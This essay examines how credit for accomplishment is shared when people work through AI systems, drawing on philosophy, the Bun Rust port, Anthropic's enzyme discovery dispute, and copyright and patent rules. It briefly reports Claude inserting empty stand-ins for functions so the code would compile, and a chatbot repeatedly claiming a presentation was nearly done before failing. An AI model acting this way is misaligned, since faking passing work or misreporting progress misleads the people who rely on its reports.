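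This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but a less serious one for a theory of accomplishment. We can accept both that Morris knows where the tower is and that finding out was no great accomplishment of his. He also had the power to find out, because visitors to a busy station can nearly always get directions by asking. Mara is in much the same position when she sends her AI system a one-line request.

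### Sharing the credit

Greco replied that more than one person can deserve credit for the same outcome. In his example, a footballer receives a brilliant, almost impossible pass and kicks the ball into an open goal. The player who passed it contributed most to the goal, but the scorer still deserves some credit. He would deserve none if he had not been paying attention and the ball had bounced in off his head. Sosa similarly replied that when we learn something from other people, the truth of our belief may be due to a competence spread across several people, of which we have only part.

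So Morris can have a little of the credit and the stranger most of it. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us how to work out the shares. An obvious method is to ask how much difference each party made. Suppose Mara has no chance of a suitable program without the AI system, a 10% chance if the system has to guess what her business needs, and a 90% chance if she describes it. Her description adds nothing if we count her contribution first and 80 percentage points if we count it second, which is 40 on average. The system adds 90 points or 10, depending on the order, which is 50 on average. (Game theorists call these averages Shapley values.)

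This method gives Mara 40 of the 90 points, nearly half the credit, even if she wrote the description in ten minutes. The figure reasonably measures how much the result depended on her, but it greatly overstates what she accomplished because it doesn't account for how easy her part was.

### Difficulty and the achievement gap

In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes some product. A process is difficult if it takes enough effort, so the same task can be an achievement for one person and not for another. To cause the product competently, a person must understand well enough how her activity brings it about.

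Mara's one-line request isn't difficult. If she instead pastes together fragments from the internet until something happens to run, she may work very hard, but she has little idea why the result works, so she doesn't cause it competently. Her sister meets both conditions. Mara could too if she spent three days establishing the overtime rules, checked the program against last year's payslips and sent it back five times. We should then describe her achievement as getting a correct payroll program made, not as writing one.

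*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) adapts Bradford's account to the workplace. It weighs four factors together: the value of what a worker produces, whether she plays a significant and non-lucky part in causing it, how much effort, time and attention she puts in, and whether she acts voluntarily. Unlike Bradford's account, it doesn't require great effort. Mozart may have composed an opera with less effort than a lesser composer needed, and it could be just as great an achievement. Pointless effort doesn't add to an achievement either, so Mara would earn no extra credit by typing her request with one finger.

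They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. Machines take over the more valuable tasks, reduce the effort and sacrifice required of the worker, and weaken the causal connection between her activity and the product. The result is an "achievement gap", in which it is hard to find anyone to praise for a good outcome. They describe this as the inverse of a responsibility gap, in which it is hard to find anyone to blame for a bad one.

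Danaher and Nyholm think the gap is smallest when people design a product and machines carry out the design, because the people keep the creative part of the work. But even these people can lose some of the achievement. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol using strategies that surprised its designers. The designers built and supervised the program, but Danaher and Nyholm say they were not responsible in any meaningful sense for its particular winning moves.

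This is plausible for the moves, but the designers were trying to produce a program that could play Go better than anyone alive, not particular moves, and doing so was a greater achievement than winning a single game. So whether there is a gap depends on which product we ask about. The argument about who gets to supervise seems stronger. Only a few people do this kind of work, while many others maintain machines or follow their instructions, like a warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm.

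One reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens achievement at work, but argues that the idea of an achievement gap rests on several conceptual ambiguities and that such gaps are much less worrying than the general threat. Another reply separates the claim that some gaps will appear from the claim that workers will have fewer opportunities for achievement overall. Danaher and Nyholm's examples support the first claim well. To establish the second, we would also have to count what people achieve with machines that they could never have attempted without them, such as a software business designed and run by a woman with no programming skills.

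### When one agent's act counts as another's

Sometimes a person does something through a helper in a stronger sense. If Mara authorises a solicitor to sign a lease for her and the solicitor signs it, Mara has taken the lease. Kirk Ludwig calls this proxy agency, in which one agent's doing something counts as another agent's doing it. His *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014) is mainly about groups, such as a company that makes an announcement through its spokesperson. The spokesperson's words count as the company's announcement because the people involved accept a rule that gives the words this status, and because the spokesperson has been given the role and is acting within it.

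Proxy agency works only for acts that such a rule can create, such as taking a lease, making an announcement or casting a vote. If Mara sends a concert pianist to play in her place, she hasn't played the piano, whatever she and the audience have agreed. Similarly, if she authorises her AI system to submit the finished program to the tax office, the submission may count as hers, but no authorisation makes it true that she wrote the code.

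An act can count as a person's own without being much of an accomplishment. Mara took the lease entirely by proxy and owes the rent just as if she had signed it herself, but any skill in the drafting was the solicitor's. It is an open question whether an AI system can occupy a role in the way Ludwig's spokesperson does. If it can't, we may have to treat the submission as something Mara did with a tool.

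### The Bun port

A software project from 2026 shows how these accounts apply to much larger work. Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, was written mostly in the programming language Zig until that year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), reports how he moved it to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He used about 50 automated workflows, in which up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. The copies translated 535,496 lines of Zig, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests 11 days after the start.

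The account is his own, and he discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. It is unusually detailed, though, so we can separate the parts of the work:

| Part of the work | Sumner | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim | Decided to try Rust, and to port everything at once | No part that he mentions |
| Specifying the result | Asked for a close translation, spent about three hours discussing how to do it, and read the guides | Wrote the guides to translating the code and managing its memory |
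| Doing it | Set up the workflows and had them changed when they went wrong | Wrote the code, at up to 1,300 lines a minute |
| Checking it | Monitored the output, read much of the code beside the original, and confirmed that the tests were really running | Reviewed every change, using two separate copies that looked only for faults |

The table leaves out the large contribution of the existing code and tests. The old code specified in great detail what the new code had to do, and the tests, which make over a million checks, showed whether the new code did it. Sumner had written the first version of Bun in a year, before AI systems could help, and he and others had worked on it since. Much of the specification was therefore human work done before the 11 days began.

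Whether the port succeeded through Sumner's ability depends on what we compare it with. He says he did not just tell Claude to rewrite Bun without making mistakes. He tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. When several copies of Claude began to interfere with each other's work, he had the workflow changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when told to get the code to compile, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of functions that didn't compile, so Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Somebody with the same model but less skill would probably have failed, and compared with that person, Sumner succeeded mostly because of his ability.

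But if we ask why Sumner could do this in 2026 and not a few years earlier, most of the answer is the model. He estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. He also writes that one engineer "can do a lot more today than a year ago". This claim about power may well be true, but it gives him no extra credit, because the change is in the model. Greco's account does not specify which comparison to make. The first comparison seems better for judging Sumner, because we usually judge people's performances against what others could have done with the same equipment.

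On Bradford's account, directing the port was fairly clearly an achievement. Sumner understood the old code and how his workflows were producing the new code, so he caused the result competently. He also watched the work for most of the 11 days. Willison (2026) calls it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", praising Sumner's direction of the work more than the Rust code.

The first draft of the translation had about 16,000 compiler errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes fixing them as a herculean task for an engineer, but not for Claude. Sumner can't claim the effort that engineers would have needed to translate the code, since he didn't make it. If Claude exerts no effort in the relevant sense, the translation isn't its achievement by Bradford's standard either. The translation is then no one's achievement,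 though it might have been that of three people working for a year.

However, the port may not have taken an achievement away from anyone. Sumner says his team would never have spent that year on it, because they would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features, and that realistically they would have stayed with Zig. If he is right, the port added an achievement without displacing another. A port might displace one at a company that had already hired three people to do the work.

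Sumner is also in a better position than AlphaGo's designers, because he could compare any piece of the new code with the old code it came from, whereas they had nothing to compare a surprising move with. On Danaher and Nyholm's account, this makes his part in the details less a matter of luck. On Ludwig's account, Claude's changes might count as the Bun project's, because Sumner authorised the process and accepted the result into the official version. But he pressed the button to accept it himself, so we don't need proxy agency to explain why that decision was his.

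If Sumner takes credit for the checking, he should also take some of the blame for what it missed. It would be inconsistent to credit him with the code that works and blame only Claude for the faults. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a placeholder number left in the new code reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Neither the reviewing copies nor the tests had caught it. The port is still an achievement, especially as the new version also fixes 128 older bugs.

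### The enzyme dispute

In the second case, the helper had far more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the enzyme system "autonomously", with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A long series of repeated DNA sequences lies next to the enzyme's gene and resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

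Anthropic's scientists chose the aim. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they asked Claude to search a huge database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. This request left open what would make an example interesting. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues present this openness as an advantage in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Ordinary search programs look for features that somebody has listed in advance, so they miss anything odd that isn't on the list.

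Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* describes a search by Claude in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed repeats, measured their spacing and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work and found that the repeats are copied into a set of short RNAs, though nobody yet knows what the system does.

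If this account is correct, the agent's ability to notice something odd mainly explains why anyone at Anthropic found the repeats. The scientists who wrote the prompt are closer to Morris than Sumner is, because they knew whom to ask and understood the answer well enough to test it. The tests took skill and may well be an achievement on Bradford's account, but what they achieved was confirming a lead, not spotting it. Similarly, the scientists could competently cause a search that was likely to find something new without competently causing the discovery of these particular repeats.

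Anthropic also built the helper, so it can claim the kind of credit that AlphaGo's designers can. Yoon and colleagues trace Claude's behaviour to internal signals in its Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes the discovery less mysterious than AlphaGo's moves, but explaining afterwards how a model noticed something is different from designing the model to notice it. The six scientists who signed the preprint did not list Claude as an author. If Claude can't deserve credit, its share doesn't automatically pass to them, just as the stranger's share wouldn't pass to Morris if the stranger turned out to be a talking map. Claiming that the system worked autonomously helps advertise the model, but it leaves the company's biologists with less credit for the discovery.

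Proxy agency doesn't help the scientists much either. The company's announcement was its own act even though particular employees wrote it, just as a person can sign a lease through an agent. But noticing a pattern is more like playing the piano, which a person can't do through someone else, so Claude noticing the pattern doesn't count as the scientists noticing it.

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not published their results, but had shared key findings with Anthropic's models while using them over the past three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre said they had identified the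 repeats and the associated protein more than a year earlier. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on what they shared. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

If no information passed from Mestre's group to Claude, the two discoveries were independent. Credit for success through ability doesn't require being first; two people can each deserve credit for solving the same crossword. Mestre's group would have full credit for its own work, and Claude's search would be just as much a success despite coming later. Priority and novelty are separate questions. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described a reverse transcriptase of this kind and the non-coding region beside it. Anthropic claims only to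 have recognised the repeats and linked them to the enzyme and a neighbouring gene.

If the group's findings did reach the model through training, Mestre's group would be in the position of Lackey's stranger, and its knowledge might explain much of the scientists' success. One important difference is that Morris knows somebody told him the way, so he can thank the stranger and pass on the credit, whereas neither Anthropic's scientists nor Mestre's group would have known that the group had helped. The scientists would be honest in claiming a discovery, but wrong about how much of it came from the search.

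There is currently little reason to believe this happened. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work, and Mestre himself raises it only as a possibility. However, the denial comes from the company whose claim is in dispute, and outsiders can't easily check what the model was trained on. The records of the search don't settle the matter either. Yoon and colleagues say the records show that Claude found the system by examining the DNA directly, but a model that had learned about these repeats in training might do the same and be more likely to stop at the right place.

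A better test would repeat the search with a model that Anthropic finished training before Mestre's group shared its findings. If that model also picked out the repeats, this would be strong evidence that Claude didn't need the group's help. If it missed them, we would learn much less, because an older model might just be worse at biology.

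## How law and observers assign credit for work done through others

If Mara sells her business, the buyer will want to know who owns the payroll program. A court may then have to name its author, even if philosophers can't agree on whose accomplishment it is. Rules about authorship and invention give definite answers, but they differ in what a person must have done to get the credit. They also serve other purposes, such as encouraging investment in creative work, so we can't treat them simply as theories of accomplishment.

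### Employers and customers

American copyright law treats an employer as the author of whatever an employee creates as part of the job. If Mara's employee writes the payroll program, Mara is legally its author, even if she has never looked at the code. This "work made for hire" rule requires no skill, effort or understanding from her, only that she employ the person who wrote it. Few people would call the program her accomplishment just because the law names her as author. The rule makes more sense as a way to settle ownership in advance.

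People who only commission a work usually aren't treated the same way. In a 1989 US Supreme Court case, a non-profit organisation had the idea for a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The Court held that the artist was an author because he had sketched the design and carried it out. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) reviews this and similar cases. It notes that a lower court said commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed suggestions was not enough to make the organisation a joint author.

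In another case, much like Mara's, a company called Payday commissioned some software and claimed to be an author of it. A federal appeals court said that someone who supplies the idea for a program is no more its author than someone who supplies the disk that holds it. So if a freelancer writes Mara's program from her description, the freelancer is normally the author, though Mara can buy the rights.

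However, a customer can be the author if the helper adds nothing of substance. One man asked a printer to rescale and print a collection of maps, and gave such specific directions that only "simple transcription" remained. The court held that he was the author, and said that the helper's part must be rote or mechanical. To meet this standard, Mara would have to dictate her program almost line by line, which she can't do because she can't program.

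### Why prompts are not enough

In January 2025 the Copyright Office applied this reasoning to AI systems. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over a system's output to count as its authors.

To illustrate the point, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also described the weather, the lighting and the framing, and asked for "highly detailed wood". The picture showed the cat and the pipe but not the wood. The Office hadn't specified the cat's breed, colouring or pose, or asked for the human hand that was holding the newspaper. When it ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

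The Office argues that a prompt conveys an idea, while the system largely determines how that idea is expressed, and copyright protects only the expression. Revising the prompt many times doesn't help, because the Office thinks this is like rolling the dice again. The effort involved doesn't count either, since American copyright law rewards originality, not "sweat of the brow". Picking the result one likes best isn't enough. Daniel Gervais, a law professor whose comments the Office cites, argues that if he goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one that fits his idea, he hasn't become its author.

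Whether someone is the author of a work is a different question from how much power they have. The Office judges authorship by the degree of human control, not by whether the outcome is predictable. Suppose Mara gets a working payroll program 99 of the 100 times she asks for one. Her power to get a program is then about as great as it could be. But the system determines the organisation of the code and the wording of the payslip messages, so she is not the author of either.

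Some people who sent comments to the Office disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person should count as the author if her instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her own original conception. A publishers' association compared repeated prompting to a painter dabbing at a canvas until it matches her vision, while the Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel.

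The better comparison seems to depend on how the system handles a correction. If Mara asks for larger type on the payslips and the system redesigns them from scratch, she is spinning the wheel. If it enlarges only the type, she is more like the painter, and after two hundred such corrections much of the design may be hers. The Office accepts that its conclusion may not hold if future systems give users more control. Its examples come mostly from image and music generators, so its argument is weaker for a system that can rewrite one function in a program without changing the others.

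A person can also be the author of part of the result. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face and some rosebuds by hand, then had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The Office registered the picture, but only for the human drawing still clearly visible in it. If Mara wrote the text of the payslips and the system put it into the program, she would likewise be the author of the text. The new version of the Bun project's code may also contain some human authorship, because Claude translated it from code that humans wrote.

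The Office doesn't let Mara claim the rest by treating the AI system as her employee, because an AI system is not an author and cannot enter into a contract. If she gives an employee a one-line instruction and he writes the program, she is the author, but if an AI system writes exactly the same code from the same instruction, nobody is. Her contribution is the same in both cases, so authorship under American copyright law can't depend on that contribution alone.

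The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged the requirement that an author be human. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he applied in 2019 to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and two federal courts upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the human authorship requirement in a later case.

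Thaler's defeat is weak evidence of how courts would treat people who write careful prompts. He had described the picture as created autonomously by a machine, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must do to count as the author.

### Making the necessary arrangements

Under section 9(3) of Britain's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Taylor Wessing's *Who is the author of AI created art* explains that a work is computer-generated in this sense only if it has no human author. The person treated as the author in law is therefore not the author in the ordinary sense. The rule has a parallel in the same Act, which treats the producer of a sound recording as its author.

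The rule is close to the idea of power-to, because authorship depends on who brought the work about, regardless of whose skill went into it. Mara opened an account, described her business and asked for a program, and the program would not exist without those steps. She therefore has a good claim in Britain to be its author, even if her request was only one line long.

But the rule concerns what a person did, so having the power to get a program doesn't make Mara an author if she never asks for one. It is also unclear who makes the arrangements when an AI system reads her email and writes a program unasked. Mara may have done so by switching on the setting that allows this. The supplier also has a claim, whether or not she asks for the program, because training the model and running the computers were just as necessary as what she did.

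Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, asks how the provision fits with copyright's originality requirement and what could justify the provision. The first question is difficult because originality normally comes from a human author, and these works have none. A defender could say that the rule rewards people for causing useful works to exist. That is a reasonable aim, but the rule would then reward investment more than accomplishment.

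The government may remove this rule. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* reports that a public consultation found it uncertain and little used. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* reports that in March 2026 the government said it would keep the provision under review but would prefer to remove it. The rule was still law in mid-2026, when the official copy of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* listed no outstanding changes to section 9.

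### Conceiving an invention

American patent law credits an invention to whoever conceived it. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) applies this rule to inventions made with AI's help. Only a human can be an inventor. Conceiving an invention means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing, so a general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The idea must be clear enough in the inventor's mind that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experiment.

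Patent law can give someone full credit for an invention they couldn't have built alone. Suppose Mara wants a better clock for recording her staff's hours. If she works out a new mechanism and an AI system produces the technical drawings, she is the inventor because she conceived the invention, even if she could never have made the drawings herself. If she just tells the system to design a clock that nobody can cheat, she has supplied only a goal.

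The guidance also allows inventors to use "the services, ideas, and aid of others" without having to share the title of inventor. It cites an 1853 decision about Samuel Morse and the telegraph, in which the Supreme Court said that seeking advice from the best sources and acting on it did not reduce Morse's merit. The Patent Office puts AI systems in the same category as laboratory equipment and research databases, and it accepts that they may generate ideas.

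Inventorship is less clear when the system generates the whole invention. Suppose Mara asks for a clock that nobody can cheat, and the system describes a mechanism, which she reads and understands. The clock probably has no inventor, because Mara had only a goal before she read the description. She now has a definite and complete idea of the mechanism, which may count as conceiving it, but if an engineer had described it to her, the engineer would be the inventor. Similarly, under the guidance, a person who recognises that a new plant is unique and reproduces it can't patent it unless she also contributed to its creation.

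The Patent Office's previous guidance, from February 2024, applied the test for joint inventors to people working with AI. Among other things, the test requires each person to have made a significant contribution to the invention. The Office has withdrawn this approach, reasoning that an AI system can't be a joint inventor, so a person who works only with an AI system isn't inventing jointly with anyone. The test still applies between humans. If Mara and her sister design the clock with an AI system's help, each must have contributed something significant to count as a joint inventor, and merely explaining to the other what is already well known doesn't qualify.

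### How people who give orders judge their own part

Laws record what legislators, judges and officials have decided. Experiments can show how other people apply the idea of credit. Because credit is an ordinary idea, if a philosophical account of it conflicted with nearly everyone's judgements, we might suspect that the account described something else. But experiments can't show that those judgements are correct. If most people gave a ghostwriter no credit for a memoir, they could be wrong, perhaps because they had only seen the name on the cover.

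Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action. They recruited 36 women in groups of three. One woman, the "agent", pressed one of two keys, which either gave a second woman a real and painful electric shock or did nothing. In half the trials, the agent chose freely while the third woman, the "commander", watched. In the other half, the commander told her which key to press. The agent earned five euro cents for each shock, and so did the commander if she had ordered it. Every woman took each role in turn.

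A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the women estimated the delay. People tend to perceive this delay as shorter when they have moved voluntarily than when something else has made them move. Researchers therefore treat short estimates as an indirect sign of a strong sense of agency. Afterwards, the women also rated how responsible they had felt. These were the averages:

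| Role | Estimated delay | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent, obeying orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander, watching | 475 ms | – |

Commanders said they felt about as responsible as free agents did; the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. But their estimates of the delay were almost the same whether they were giving orders or just watching. On this measure, obeying orders reduced the agent's sense of agency without a matching increase in the commander's.

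Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders say they feel responsible because they know they ought to. Another possibility is that the estimates depend on whether a person's own movement caused the tone, while the ratings reflect her opinion about who decided. If so, the ratings are better evidence of how people assign credit and blame, and a commander who felt no agency could still be right to call herself responsible.

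In this first experiment, commanders spoke their orders and then judged the delay after someone else's key press, which might explain their long estimates. In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders gave orders by pressing a key and judged the delay from that key press. Their estimates still didn't depend on whether the agent had to obey. But this delay included the agent's reaction time, so the researchers couldn't compare commanders with agents directly.

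In the second experiment, commanders felt 90% responsible on average when the agent had to obey them, but only 42% when she was free to ignore them. They still felt 64% responsible when the agent had to obey on-screen instructions that the computer chose at random, regardless of which key the commander had pressed.

When the computer chose at random, the commander had no more power over the outcome than Mara has with a helper who tosses a coin. Agents who were free to ignore their orders followed them about two thirds of the time, though they would have matched some of those orders by chance. Yet commanders felt less responsible for what those agents did than for the results of the random instructions.

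Perhaps this was because a free agent can take over the responsibility, whereas a random process can't. Or the reason may be money, since commanders earned nothing from shocks when the agent was free to choose. In either case, the ratings reflected something other than the commander's power over the outcome.

If people pass responsibility to a helper who chooses freely, it matters whether they see an AI system as choosing. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* describes an argument that people feel less agency when they work with another person because they imagine what that person might do. If that is right, they should not feel less agency with a helper that seems to have no intentions. Mara's AI system talks to her and makes suggestions, so she may see it as more like a colleague than a machine.

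These findings may not apply to credit, because the experiments were about shocks and so mainly concern responsibility for harm. Someone who accepts 90% of the responsibility for a shock she ordered might claim much less of the praise for a painting she commissioned.

### How people judge AI-assisted work

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), He, Houde and Weisz studied credit more directly by asking knowledge workers about work done with a partner. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) summarises the research as showing that people assign credit according to the type and amount of the AI system's contribution and how much initiative it took. So the credit people gave Mara for her program would probably depend on whether she or the system had suggested the overtime rules, as well as on who wrote more of it.

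*Who Shaped What?* (2026) reviews several studies of how people judge creative contributions and finds that they consider originality, effort and control as well as the amount of activity. This fits philosophical accounts on which an achievement takes effort and the person's own competence has to explain the result. But it supports those accounts only modestly, because philosophers usually test their theories against intuitions much like the ones these studies collect.

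People can also understand credit well and still get the facts wrong. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) traces who shaped the aims of a piece of work, not only who wrote each part. Its findings suggest that AI systems have limited influence on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements, and that users don't always notice this. For example, Mara asks for a payroll program, and the system asks whether it should round overtime to the nearest quarter hour. She says yes without much thought, and a month later she may remember the policy as her own.

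*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) likewise finds that people misremember which work they created with AI and which they created without it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites research in which writers claimed authorship of AI-assisted text that they didn't feel they owned. It also reports that programmers' sense of ownership varies with how autonomous the system is.

A complete record of Mara's conversation with the system would correct her memory by showing who first mentioned quarter-hours, and perhaps which of the system's questions led to her other decisions. But *When No One Owns the Judgment* points out that the record can't show whether the system's contribution should reduce a person's professional credit. That depends on the norms of her profession. An accountant may lose no credit for accepting a suggested rounding rule, while a student who accepts one during an exam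 on overtime rules might lose most of her marks.

People seem much more willing to count an AI system's help as part of their own power. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. One man had fixed a door after a chatbot recognised a part whose name he didn't know. A flight attendant said that AI had helped her become a DJ despite a gap in her skills. Participants generally described such gains as increases in what they could do themselves, although much of the ability was in the system.

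These reports are good evidence of how people think about their power, but much weaker evidence of how much they have. One participant, called Rhonda in the study, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that it had nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to prepare it herself. She still felt that AI had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to over 80%. She may have been right about her life as a whole, since she also credited the chatbot with helping her leave a religious cult. But she had much less power to get a presentation from the chatbot than she had thought.

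Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not lead to material gains or lasting ability. Participants who described their lives as unpredictable tended to report the largest gains, which could mean either that AI helped them most or that they hoped for the most from it. The study recruited only daily users, so it would have missed people who tried chatbots and gave up. Several of the researchers work for Google, which makes a chatbot.

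Dagmar, a German lawyer in the study, used chatbots to translate documents for her practice but feared others would think she was lazy. She may well be able to produce more translations than before but deserve less praise for each.
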